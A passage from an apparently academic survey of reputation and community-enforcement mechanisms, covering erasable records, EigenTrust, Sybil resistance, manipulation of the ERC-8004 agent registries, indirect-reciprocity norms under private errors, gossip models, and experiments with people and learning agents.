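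Bob tells the truth only if the stakes are 10 or less, and at those stakes nobody needs his report. Ali and Miller prove that no equilibrium with permanent ostracism gives anyone a higher expected payoff than partners could get by relying on their own threats. They expect the result to hold even if agents can also invent events, since this only gives agents more ways to deviate.

Forgiveness helps because it gives Bob something to lose. If Ann will return one day, Bob can expect to work with her again, but if he cheats Carol in the meantime, he must first wait to be forgiven himself. Ali and Miller prove that temporary ostracism can do strictly better than permanent ostracism if the agents are patient enough or the community is large enough.

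Punishment in the neighbours' rating protocol lasts only one period, and the punished agent goes on giving, so its victims would lose nothing by reporting it. But if agents did the reporting instead of the modules, they could gain from false accusations. In the ring of four, an agent whose neighbour has a bad rating still receives half a unit from it and doesn't have to give half a unit back, so each agent could save 0.5 by getting an innocent neighbour demoted. Benso's reward phase creates a similar temptation, since agents who punish somebody receive a bonus afterwards. This is one reason his protocol has to stop false accusations from spreading.

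### Records that agents can erase

An agent may also be able to suppress reports about itself. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, gives the example of restaurants that bribe customers to remove bad reviews. Pei also cites research in which only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey found far more dissatisfied buyers.

Agents in Pei's model meet random partners from a large population. Each interaction produces a signal about an agent's behaviour, which the agent can erase before it enters the record. A partner sees the remaining signals but not how many interactions the agent has had, so the record does not show whether any signals were erased.

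Pei proves that agents who live long enough almost never cooperate, however patient they are. An agent can always erase today's signal and keep its record as it was, so its prospects never get worse. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if a good signal improves those prospects by at least as much as the agent gives up by cooperating. Prospects can't improve without limit, so an agent has a reason to cooperate only a limited number of times, and these make up a smaller share of its life the longer it lives.

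Pei's proof gives a bound on that share. With the payoffs of the two-agent sharing game and a patience of 0.95, agents who stay for an average of 100 periods cooperate at most 47% of the time. The bound falls to 5.6% for 1,000 periods and 0.6% for 10,000.

Agents with medium lifespans can sustain some cooperation if they gain less by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. "Juniors", who have never cooperated, cooperate with "seniors", who have cooperated at least once and now defect against everybody. This resembles the dues required of newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's scheme. If agents live too long, the population fills up with seniors, and becoming one is no longer worthwhile. When the gain from defecting is the same against cooperators and defectors, as in the sharing game, Pei finds no cooperation in any equilibrium that would survive small private differences in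 payoffs.

The result depends on erased signals leaving no trace. A platform could weaken the result by showing an agent's number of transactions next to its reviews, so readers can see how many reviews are missing. Neighbours on a fixed network already know when they have met. Wolitzky's tokens go further by making silence count as bad news.

### Computing a rating from everybody's reports

Even when agents report honestly, a network needs a way to combine their reports into a rating. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents EigenTrust, an algorithm designed for file-sharing that does this without a central server.

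Each user i counts its satisfactory downloads from user j and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It sets negative results to zero and divides by the total over all users. The results c_ij add up to 1, so each user has the same amount of trust to distribute. A user's global rating t_j is then the sum of the trust it gets from others, weighted by their own ratings:

t_j = (1 − a) × (the sum over users i of c_ij × t_i) + a × p_j.

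Here p_j is positive only for a few users whom the designers trust from the start, and a is the weight on them. The users' computers repeat this calculation until the ratings settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 users.

The trusted users are essential. Suppose A is trusted from the start and gives 80% of its trust to B and 20% to X, which has supplied it with a few good files. B gives all its trust to A. X and its accomplice Y give all theirs to each other. If a = 0, trust flows from A to X and never returns, so X and Y end up with all of it. They hold 33% of the trust if a = 0.2, and 12.5% if a = 0.5. Raising a protects against such groups but gives less weight to ordinary users' experience.

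In EigenTrust, several other users compute each user's rating. A hash function chooses them by turning the user's identifier into an apparently random position, and anyone who needs the rating takes the majority answer. This could protect against agents who tamper with their own modules, provided that most of the users computing the rating are honest. In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of users worked together to subvert it.

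EigenTrust assumes that a user who provides good files also gives honest opinions, and X shows how a cheat can exploit this assumption. EigenTrust also gives strangers and known cheats the same local score of zero. A rating protocol meant to serve newcomers but refuse deviators would need to distinguish between them.

### Fake identities

Y might not be a separate user. An attacker can create many identities, known as Sybils, and have them praise one another. Unlike whitewashing, a Sybil attack uses many identities at once.

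In the EigenTrust example with a = 0.5, X would have a rating of 6.7% without Y, because X's own trust would then go to A by default. Inventing Y raises X's rating to 8.3%. More fakes would not raise X's rating or the group's total of 12.5%, as long as no honest user trusted them.

Many other rating rules have no such limit. Traupman reports a proof that any symmetric rating is vulnerable to Sybils. A rating is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of reports and not on which agent is which. In a 2005 argument by Cheng and Friedman, an attacker builds a fake copy of the whole network, with a fake agent for every real one and a fake report for every real report. Because the copy has the same pattern of reports as the original, a symmetric rule gives the attacker's copy of the most trusted agent the same rating as the real one.

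An asymmetric rule starts from a particular agent, such as the one asking for the rating. Cheng and Friedman showed that certain asymmetric rules are Sybil-proof, including some based on flow. In one such rule, each link's capacity is the trust that one agent places in another, and the rating that i gives j is the largest amount that can flow from i to j through the network. Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, illustrate why fake identities don't help. If honest agents have extended only two links to an attacker's group, each with a capacity of 10, no more than 20 can flow into the group. The attacker can create thousands of identities and give them links to one another with a capacity of 1,000, but the limit remains 20.

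Each agent's rating of j now depends on that agent's position in the network, so the rating is no longer a public label shared by everybody. Sybil-proofness also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Seuken and Parkes proved in 2011 that rating mechanisms with three particular properties can't prevent the most profitable kind of Sybil attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* shows that their result no longer holds under a stricter definition of the attacker's benefit, and proposes minimum requirements for resisting such attacks.

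### Registries for AI agents

These problems now arise in practice for AI agents that choose and pay for one another's services. ERC-8004, a standard for agent registries on blockchains, went live on Ethereum in January 2026. One registry gives each agent an identity, and a second records feedback from its clients. A third is meant for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched it on the main networks by mid-May. By October 2026, agents had more than 550,000 identities in blockchain-based markets, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate.

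The feedback registry enforces only one rule against false feedback: an agent's registered owner or operator can't rate it. An owner can get around this by opening a new wallet. Clients may attach proof that they paid for a service, but the registry neither requires nor checks it. Clients can withdraw feedback, but it stays visible and marked as withdrawn, which avoids the silent erasure in Pei's model. The standard leaves readers to decide which reviewers to trust.

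Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and feedback record on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working service address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
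| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing a score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first funds from the same source. This evidence is indirect, since unrelated people can share a first funding source. But the largest groups also reused scores and text templates across many agents, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never made the kind of transfer that clients there use to pay agents.

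Manipulation is so cheap partly because the registry's own summary is a plain average with almost no limit on individual scores. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought its average to zero. Limiting scores to 100 wouldn't help much, because the median agent needs only one more perfect score to pass 90. The median agent on Base had received a total of $0.70 in payments, about 259 times what it costs to manipulate its score.

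Xiong and colleagues conclude that the registry can't serve as a trust signal in its present form. They recommend that it require evidence of a real transaction, use a median instead of an average, and limit the influence of reviewers with a common source of funds. They also want reviewers to put up a deposit, which they would lose if somebody successfully disputed their feedback. They haven't tested these changes, and their data don't show whether manipulated scores have cost anyone money.

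AgentValve uses flow to limit how much money false ratings can put at risk. A payment goes through only if the paths from the buyer to the seller have enough trust capacity, and the system reserves that capacity until the buyer gives feedback. Good or neutral feedback frees it for later payments, while bad feedback destroys it. The total that honest buyers have at risk with dishonest sellers can therefore never exceed the capacity of the links from honest agents to dishonest ones.

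A dishonest buyer could use false complaints to destroy the capacity that honest agents need. But it must first gain a link into the honest part of the network, which it can do only by paying honest sellers and giving them good feedback. Its complaints also use up the capacity of that link, so if paths have at most four links, a buyer that has paid honest sellers $100 can destroy no more than $300 of capacity between honest agents.

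Zhang, Luo and Kate tested a prototype on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on artificial data. Losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 Sybils. It cost $0.04 to $0.21 to approve a typical payment, which is a lot for agents that sell services for a few cents.

Like EigenTrust, AgentValve needs some participants whom everybody trusts from the start. These "trust roots" provide the first links, and a new seller pays one of them a fee to join, like the entry fee that Friedman and Resnick considered. AgentValve can't tell whether a complaint is true. It makes false complaints expensive and limits the damage they do, but an honest seller can still lose capacity because a buyer lied.

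## When agents hold private opinions instead of one shared rating

When each agent watches the others and judges them for itself, its assessments are private opinions. Even honest agents can then disagree about a partner, because one may misread an act that another saw correctly, and they may treat that partner differently as a result.

Most research on private opinions comes from evolutionary game theory. In the equilibrium models described so far, an agent complies because it would lose by deviating. In an evolutionary model, each agent follows a strategy, and strategies spread because agents copy those who earn more. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few agents who try a different one earn less than everybody else. Payoffs are usually long-run averages, with no discount factor. Most of these models match agents at random, in what the field calls a "well-mixed" population, instead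 of placing them on a fixed network.

### Eight ways to judge a donor

The standard setting is the donation game, a version of Zhang and colleagues' gift-giving game with one random donor and one random recipient per round. The donor again chooses whether to give up c so that the recipient gets b. Observers then judge the donor good or bad. A norm specifies how agents should judge donors and whom they should help.

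The simplest norm is image scoring, which, as described earlier, gives agents no reason to refuse a bad recipient. Errors also cause refusals to spread. An agent that fails to help by accident gets a bad reputation, so the next donor refuses to help it and gets a bad reputation too. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* traces the doubts about image scoring to theoretical work on such errors.

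Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 4,096 norms that take account of the donor's act and of whether each partner was already good or bad. They found eight that keep cooperation stable when ratings are public, now known as the "leading eight". Under all eight, helping a good recipient makes a donor good and refusing one makes it bad, while a good donor that refuses a bad recipient stays good. The norms differ in three other cases:

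| Norm | A good donor helps a bad recipient | A bad donor helps a bad recipient | A bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2, Consistent Standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3, Simple Standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6, Stern Judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7, Staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8, Judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

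Donors help good recipients and refuse bad ones, except that under L1 and L2 a bad donor also helps a bad recipient.

### Errors that everyone shares

Errors do fairly little harm as long as everybody sees the same wrong rating. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, work out which norms are stable under public ratings at any error rate. Let V be the long-run advantage of a good rating over a bad one. For each combination of donor and recipient ratings, let r be the amount by which helping, instead of refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good rating. A norm is stable exactly when

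- rV > c wherever the donor should help, and
- rV < c wherever the donor should refuse.

Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, the donor's old rating doesn't affect its new one, and V is b. If each new rating is wrong with probability μ, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good rating from μ to 1 − μ. The condition is (1 − 2μ)b > c, the same as in the central protocol of Zhang and colleagues but without discounting. If 10% of new ratings are wrong, b must be more than 1.25 times c.

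The general formula for V gives slightly different limits for other norms. Under Standing, bad agents help one another, so a bad rating does less harm and the limit rises to 1.28. Under Staying, two bad agents can't restore their ratings by dealing with each other. A bad rating therefore lasts longer, and the limit falls to 1.14.

Missing information can matter more than errors, depending on what is missing. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two cases, again with public ratings. In the first, the community sees only a fraction q of all acts, which doesn't change the conditions for cooperation. Each act is less likely to affect the donor's rating, but a rating lasts 1/q times as long, and the two effects cancel.

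In the second case, the community sees every act, but a donor can look up the recipient's rating only with probability q. Donors help recipients whose rating is unknown, so a bad agent still gets some help. When errors are rare, cooperation requires qb > c, so at q = 0.5 the benefit b must be more than twice the cost c.

Kim and Murase then let donors give up some of their own payoff to lower a bad recipient's payoff by β, instead of merely refusing to help. The condition becomes q(b + β) > c, provided that punishing doesn't reduce the donor's payoff too much. When errors are rare, few agents are bad, so donors rarely have to punish anyone.

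### How one misperception multiplies

Private errors can spread much further. Suppose A, B and C all think well of one another until A misreads one of B's acts, decides that B is bad, and refuses to help B. B and C still think B is good, so both now think A is bad. When C next meets A, C refuses to help. A considers itself good, so it concludes that C is bad too.

Whether they can reconcile depends on how A, who considers both B and C bad, judges B for helping C. Under L1, L2, L3 and L5, A thinks B is good again and helps B at the next opportunity, and B and C forgive A. Under the other four norms, A's opinion of B doesn't improve, and the split is permanent unless another error occurs.

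Disagreement also spreads when agents judge those who help B. Suppose D helps B while A wrongly thinks B is bad. Under Simple Standing, A still approves of D, as everyone else does. Under Stern Judging, A disapproves of D, so A now disagrees with the others about D as well as B.

In fact, two observers using Stern Judging who disagree about a recipient will always disagree about the donor, unless one of them makes an error. If the donor helps, only the observer who thinks the recipient is good approves. If it refuses, only the other does. Let d be the share of agents about whom two observers disagree, and x the probability that exactly one of them misjudges an act. In the long run,

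d = d(1 − x) + (1 − d)x,

which gives d = 1/2 for any x between 0 and 1. Two observers then agree no more often than two coin tosses would. If each misjudges 5% of acts, they disagree about more than 40% of agents after each agent has been a donor about ten times.

### Which norms survive competition

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the eight norms could spread when agents judge for themselves. Each simulation used b = 5 and c = 1 and gave 50 agents three possible strategies: follow one of the norms, always help, or always refuse. Each observer had a 90% chance of seeing a given act and a 5% chance of misreading it. Agents sometimes compared their average payoff with another agent's and could copy its strategy, with a 73% chance of doing so if the other earned 1 more. Very rarely, they tried a strategy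 at random.

Schmid's 2021 dissertation, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, includes the study and gives the full results. The first two columns below come from a separate simulation with 90 agents, a third of them following each strategy.

| Norm | Users who think well of a fellow user | Users who think well of a defector | Share of the norm in the long run |
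|---|---|---|---|
| L1, Standing | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| L2, Consistent Standing | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| L3, Simple Standing | 90% | 31% | 0.5% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | 0.1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | 0.5% |
| L6, Stern Judging | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| L7, Staying | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| L8, Judging | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The norms L3 to L6 almost disappeared. Under them, a bad agent becomes good by refusing another bad agent, so defectors can improve their standing by refusing one another. Agents using Judging came to think everybody was bad and refused everyone. Because they behaved just like defectors, each group made up half the population, and this share makes Judging look more successful than it was.

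Standing and Staying lasted longer but went through cycles. Agents who always help could spread among users of these norms. Defectors then exploited the helpers, and eventually the norm returned. Only Consistent Standing usually prevailed, but its users often disagreed, and the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. At benefits between 1.5 and 5, a variant whose users think badly of a good agent for refusing a bad one could also invade it.

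When agents tried random strategies more often, Standing, Consistent Standing and Staying could each coexist with unconditional helpers for long periods. Okada, Sasaki and Nakai (2017), in *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, had also found a stable mixture of discriminating agents and unconditional helpers under private monitoring.

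### Why tolerance helps and when it fails

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, showed mathematically that private opinions can support stable cooperation. Their result covers the 16 norms under which an observer judges a donor only by what the donor did and whether the observer thinks the recipient is good. These include only two of the leading eight, Simple Standing and Stern Judging. Each player observes every act, misjudges it independently with probability e, and helps only those they consider good. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki tested each norm against the other 15.

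Simple Standing can be stable. When the error rate e is small, donors help about 1 − 2e of the time, or 98% at e = 1%. At e = 10%, it is stable when b/c is 3 but not when b/c is 1.1 or 20. Stern Judging is never stable, because its users think well of half of all agents, whether those agents cooperate or defect. Two other norms can be stable but produce little or no cooperation.

A follow-up, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity* (2023), covers all eight norms but tests them only against agents who always help or always refuse. The norms fall into three groups:

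- **L1, L3, L4 and L7.** Cooperation is almost complete when errors are rare. Everyone approves when a good donor helps, whatever they think of the recipient, so disagreements don't spread this way.
- **L2 and L5.** Cooperation reaches only about 80%, but these norms are stable over a wider range of benefits. Observers disapprove of good donors who help bad recipients, so unconditional helpers lose standing.
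- **L6 and L8.** Donors help half the time or less. Defectors can always invade L6, and they can invade L8 unless the benefit is at least five to ten times the cost.

With rare misjudgements and no mistakes in acting, norms in the first group are stable only if b/c is between 1 and 2. Under Simple Standing, for example, users of the norm are in good standing with a fraction of about 1 − 2e of the others and help about that often. An agent that always helps is in good standing with about 1 − e of the others. It therefore receives eb more than a user of the norm and gives up 2ec more, so it does better if b > 2c, which sets the upper limit. The earlier paper found a wider range because even the most lenient rivals it considered sometimes misjudged a partner and refused to help.

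This limit also explains part of the conflict with the 2018 simulations, where b/c was 5. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the conflict to the two studies' different tests. They asked whether a few newcomers would earn less than the residents, while Hilbe and colleagues simulated small populations in which strategies could also spread by chance.

In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, Lee, Murase and Baek (2021) let opinions and the amount of help vary continuously. They also found that how observers judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient matters most for how quickly a group recovers from a disagreement. Missed observations mainly affected how long opinions took to settle.

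### How much agents have to agree

A donor has a reason to act on its opinion of a recipient only if observers tend to share that opinion. Suppose A thinks B is good, everybody uses Stern Judging, and a share s of observers agree with A about B. If A helps B, a share s will approve of A, and if A refuses, a share 1 − s will. Those who approve will help A when they next meet it. Helping therefore pays only if

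(2s − 1)b > c.

When b = 5c, cooperation requires more than 60% of observers to agree with A. If opinions are independent and half of all agents look good, the share who agree, s, is 50%, and no benefit is large enough to sustain cooperation.

More generally, if opinions are completely independent, A can't infer what observers think of B from its own opinion of B. Helping B then has the same expected effect on A's standing whether A thinks B is good or bad, so A has no reason to treat recipients it considers good and bad differently. Under Simple Standing, errors are independent but opinions are not, because everybody watches the same acts and usually reaches the same conclusion. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) studies what happens when opinions become synchronised in this sense.

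Generosity doesn't produce this agreement. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) lets agents sometimes think well of somebody they would normally judge bad. With 5% errors, users of Standing thought badly of one another 11.6% of the time. When they also forgave 5% of bad acts, this rose to 12.5%, and the share who thought well of a defector rose from 7.5% to 13.9%. Agents forgave at different times, which added to their disagreement. Occasionally helping a bad recipient did slightly better, since everybody could see the help, but it didn't lead to high cooperation.

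### Scores instead of good or bad

An agent is less likely to change its opinion of another after a single error if it keeps a score for each of the others. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), a score rises by one after an act the norm approves of and falls by one after any other act. An agent with a score of zero or more counts as good.

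Suppose scores run from −3 to 3, an agent always acts properly, and an observer misjudges 10% of its acts. With only two labels, the observer would consider the agent bad 10% of the time. With scores, this falls to about 0.015%, because the score usually drops below zero only after several errors close together. This calculation leaves out disagreements about recipients, but those become rarer too.

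In the simulations, four of the eight norms reached cooperation rates well above 75% even with 10% errors. Schmid's dissertation concludes that a successful norm must not make it too easy for bad agents to become good. That probably favours L1, L2, L7 and L8, under which a bad agent gets no credit for refusing another bad agent. The researchers also proved that scores make a group at least as likely to recover from a single disagreement, and at least as quick on average.

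The disadvantage is that a cheat with a score of 3 can refuse four times before an observer thinks it is bad. This hardly matters when payoffs are long-run averages. Impatient agents would find those four refusals much more tempting, so a designer using scores in a repeated game would have to recheck the incentive constraint.

### How much gossip is enough

Agents can also reach agreement by talking. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculate how much gossip this takes. Agents first judge one another privately, each having seen the donor deal with a different random recipient. Then they gossip in one of two ways:

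- **With peers.** In each of T rounds, every agent asks a random peer about each of the others and adopts the peer's opinion. In a population of N agents, this multiplies disagreement by e^(−T/N).
- **With a single source.** For each opinion, an agent asks the same randomly chosen source with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own view. This multiplies disagreement by 1 − Q².

T rounds among N agents are mathematically equivalent to asking the source a fraction Q of the time when T/N = −log(1 − Q²), where log is the natural logarithm. For example, 100 rounds among 100 agents have the same effect as asking the source about 80% of the time.

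Kawakatsu and colleagues concentrate on Stern Judging, which does best with public ratings but fails without gossip. Let u be the probability of misjudging an act, v the probability of failing to help by mistake, and k = 1/[(1 − 2u)(1 − v)]. Cooperation is stable against small numbers of defectors or unconditional helpers if b/c > k and

T/N > log{ [2 − (b/c)/(b/c − 1/(2(1 − u)))] × (b/c)/(b/c − k) }.

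With both error rates at 2%, k is 1.06. At b/c = 5, T/N must exceed 0.118, so 100 agents need 12 rounds of gossip, compared with 34 at b/c = 2 and 83 at b/c = 1.2. If b/c is below 1.06, no amount of gossip is enough.

This threshold is the point at which observers agree often enough. At b/c = 5, just over 60% of observers must share a donor's good opinion of a recipient, the same as in the earlier calculation apart from a small correction for errors. But stable cooperation can still mean a lot of refusals, as the model's equations show for 100 agents who all use Stern Judging at b/c = 5:

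| Rounds of gossip with peers | Equivalent chance of asking a single source | Donors who help | Can a few defectors invade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 49% | Yes |
| 12 | 34% | 55% | No |
| 40 | 57% | 69% | No |
| 100 | 80% | 88% | No |
| Unlimited | 100% | 94% | No |

A population of defectors also remains stable at 40 rounds, so gossip can protect cooperation but can't start it when almost everybody defects.

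Gossip works here by making opinions agree, not by making them more accurate. An agent adopts a peer's opinion whether it is right or wrong, and gossip does not change the average opinion that agents hold about unconditional helpers and defectors. Kawakatsu and colleagues also find that biased gossip can help or harm cooperation, depending on the direction and size of the bias.

A single source resembles a central record that agents consult only sometimes. Peer gossip needs no such record, but the model assumes that any agent can ask any other. On a fixed network, agents could ask only their neighbours, so opinions would probably converge first within close-knit groups, and disagreements between groups would last longer.

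### Groups and networks

In the donation game, a donor can refuse a bad recipient without hurting anyone else. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies groups where this isn't possible. Three randomly chosen agents each decide whether to contribute 1 to a common pool, which is multiplied by R and divided equally among them. If R = 2, an agent's own contribution adds only 2/3 to its share, so each agent does best by contributing nothing.

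The researchers looked for norms that support a stable cooperative strategy when reputations are public, and found 128 that do especially well. Under all of them, agents contribute when both partners are good, and good agents contribute nothing when exactly one partner is bad. With 2% errors and R = 2, payoffs stay above 90% of the maximum. At R = 1.1, where there is much less to gain from cooperating, only these 128 remain stable.

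This strictness can create a tipping point, as it does for 12 of the 128. If too few agents are good at the start, almost everybody ends up bad, because bad agents rarely meet partners with whom they could restore their reputation. This can't happen when agents interact in pairs, where the share of good agents always settles at the same level.

Agents in Nava and Piccione's networks, who must treat all their neighbours alike, face a similar problem. But they keep the same neighbours, whereas Wei and colleagues draw new groups every round. A bad agent on a fixed network could therefore be stuck with bad neighbours, and a tipping point might be harder to escape.

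Researchers disagree about whether networks make private opinions more or less of a problem. Schmid's dissertation suggests that networks could worsen the problem, because one agent may see acts that its neighbour can't. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, by contrast, list spatial structure among the mechanisms that earlier studies found to align opinions and support cooperation.

The effect of private opinions on cooperation probably depends on who sees which acts. On a fixed network, only the neighbours who decide whether to help an agent need to agree about it. In a close-knit group where everybody watches the same acts, those neighbours will usually agree. In a star network, the leaves don't see one another's dealings with the centre unless somebody tells them, so they may disagree about it. The locally public signals of Xu and colleagues avoid this disagreement because even a wrong signal reaches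 all of an agent's neighbours.

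## Experiments with people, learning agents and language models

A theorem can show that an arrangement would sustain cooperation, but not that players would reach it, because in most of these games there is also an equilibrium in which nobody helps. Researchers have therefore tested ratings and gossip with people playing for money, programs that learn by trial and error, and language models. Few of these experiments put agents on a fixed network, and few give them a reason to lie.

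### What people do with more information

In theory, people need less patience to cooperate if third parties hear about every defection. *Reputation Effects in Social Networks Do Not Promote Cooperation* (Corten, Rosenkranz and colleagues, 2016) tested this on 156 people in groups of six. In each of 40 rounds, everybody played a prisoner's dilemma with two of the other five and could treat the two differently. Each player earned 40 points if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator nothing. These are the payoffs of the two-agent sharing game, multiplied by 20 and then increased by 20.

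In one condition, players learned only the outcomes of their own games. Only the victim could punish a cheat, and the two might not meet again for several rounds, so cooperation required a discount factor of at least 5/7, or about 0.71. In the other condition, players learned the outcomes of all games in their group. If everybody refused to cooperate with a known cheat, the threshold fell to 0.5. But players did not cooperate more when they had full information.

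This may be because the threat of retaliation from victims was already strong enough. If the other five players cooperate with anyone they haven't caught cheating, a steady cooperator earns 1,600 points more over 40 rounds than under mutual defection. A player who always defects earns only 200 more if just the victims know about the cheating, and 80 more if others learn of it too. Cheating early therefore earned less in both conditions, and more information could add little to the threat. Corten and colleagues consider their results consistent with some random behaviour, or with people who learn from experience instead of calculating future punishments. An earlier experiment by Rapoport and colleagues had found more cooperation with full information, but its analysis included no significance tests.

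In *The effects of reputational and social knowledge on cooperation*, Gallo and Yan (2015) ran an experiment where people could choose their partners. They separately varied whether participants knew everybody's past actions or only those of their own connections, and whether they could see the whole network or only their own part of it. According to PsyPost's *Cooperative communities emerge in transparent social networks*, cooperation was almost twice as high when everybody's past actions were visible.

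Showing people the whole network as well did not change the total amount of cooperation, but it changed who dealt with whom. According to a Keynes Fund summary, cooperators formed their own community and earned more from dealings inside it than defectors earned inside theirs.

These participants could punish a defector by dropping the link, which agents on a fixed network can't do. The choice of partners seems to matter a great deal. Corten and colleagues describe an experiment by Rand and colleagues in which cooperation improved when partners changed frequently, but not when the network was fixed or changed slowly. With frequent changes, the cooperation rate stayed at about 60%, according to *Cooperation Survives and Cheating Pays in a Dynamic Network Structure*. In that paper's own experiment, some participants could falsify their reputations, and cooperation survived although cheating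 was profitable.

### Whether people gossip truthfully

Gallo and Yan's participants saw accurate records, whereas Samu, Számadó and Takács (2020), in *Scarce and directly beneficial reputations support cooperation*, let people rely on gossip. These people played prisoner's dilemmas with partners they couldn't choose and were unlikely to meet again. They could watch some of the other games, and each kept a private table scoring the other players from 0 to 100. After five rounds without gossip, they could also send one another a happy, neutral or sad face about a third player.

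The researchers varied whether players had a limited budget of points to give out, and whether a high score earned its owner money. Gossip significantly raised cooperation only when points were limited and high scores earned money, from 21% to 33% in the first round with gossip. In all four versions, cooperation later fell back to its starting level or lower.

The gossip was mostly accurate, since players tended to send happy faces about cooperators and sad ones about defectors. It also strongly influenced private opinions. In the researchers' statistical model, a happy face raised the target's score by 7.1 points, while seeing the target cooperate with somebody else raised it by 4.3. A sad face lowered the score by 7.0 points, but seeing a defection lowered it by only 1.4. People gave more weight to what others told them than to games they had watched, which would make a false report quite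 damaging.

Players didn't fully accept justified refusals either. When a player with a good score refused to cooperate with a badly rated partner, the refuser's score stayed good but fell somewhat. This gives people less reason to punish, as image scoring does.

When points were scarce and worth money, players with high scores attracted more negative gossip than in the other versions. This suggests that some people disparaged their rivals. *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated* (Testori, Hemelrijk and Beersma, 2022) describes similar evidence from trust games. In an experiment by Fehr and Sutter, 75% of messages were truthful, 7% were untruthful and 18% were unclear, but participants had nothing to gain by lying. Participants lied twice as often when Peters and Fonseca made them compete.

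Most of the lies were meant to help the receiver, for example by exaggerating how badly a cheat had behaved. These lies increased cooperation. In the same line of research, cooperation fell when the experimenters distorted the messages, so the motive for a lie matters as well as its frequency.

Testori and colleagues simulated agents that met at random and cooperated more with those they had heard good things about. When agents always reported that their last partner had defected, regardless of what had happened, cooperation fell far below the level reached through first-hand experience alone. Truthful gossip produced no more cooperation than first-hand experience. The agents believed everything they heard, so they lacked the protection that a second route for information, bypassing the liar, can provide.

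### Learning agents with a bonus for reputation

A reinforcement learning program starts without a strategy, tries out actions and learns to choose those that have brought high rewards. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, such programs usually learn to defect. In *Gossip Agents*, Wu and Silva (2026) studied whether gossip could change this among agents that judge one another privately.

In their model, agent i's opinion of agent j is a number from −1 to 1. When i sees j behave well or badly, it computes

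new opinion = α × (old opinion) + (1 − α) × (+1 for good behaviour, −1 for bad).

It then averages this number with the opinions of all other agents within a certain distance, the broadcast radius. A radius of zero keeps opinions private, and an unlimited radius gives all agents the same opinion. Suppose α is 0.9, four agents are within range of one another, and all have an opinion of 0.5 about j. If one of them sees j cheat, its opinion falls to 0.35, and averaging then brings all four to 0.46. Averaging thus lowers the opinions of the three agents who saw nothing, but it also shrinks the drop in the witness's opinion from 0.15 to about 0.04.

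In the prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents sat at three tables of five and changed tables at random after every round. Each agent chose one action for its whole table. Two cooperators got 2 each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 3 while its partner got 0. An agent's opinion of another rose when the other cooperated, fell when only the other defected, and stayed the same when both defected.

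Agents without reputations learned to defect steadily. With reputations, they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether the radius was 5, 10 or unlimited. Wu and Silva suggest that gossip added little because agents who keep changing tables soon see most of the others for themselves. They don't report running this game with private opinions, which would have shown whether the agents needed gossip.

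Wu and Silva also added each agent's reputation to its payoff in every round, which gave agents another reason to cooperate. If everybody else cooperates, an agent that always cooperates approaches 2 + 1 = 3 per round, and one that always defects approaches 3 − 1 = 2. An agent therefore does better by cooperating even if nobody withdraws help from defectors, so the experiment doesn't show that withdrawing help would have been enough without the bonus. The bonus resembles the subsidy for sharing in the federated-learning simulation described earlier. Wu and Silva computed it from the whole population's opinions at every radius, so somebody has to collect all the opinions even when agents share none with one another.

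They also used a game called Harvest, in which ten agents gather apples on a grid. Apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, and never grow back in a patch that has been picked bare. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while. An agent lowers its opinion of another if it sees the other take one of the last two apples in view or fire at an agent in good standing, and raises it if the other leaves such an apple alone. It also lowers its opinion of every agent nearby when no apples are in sight.

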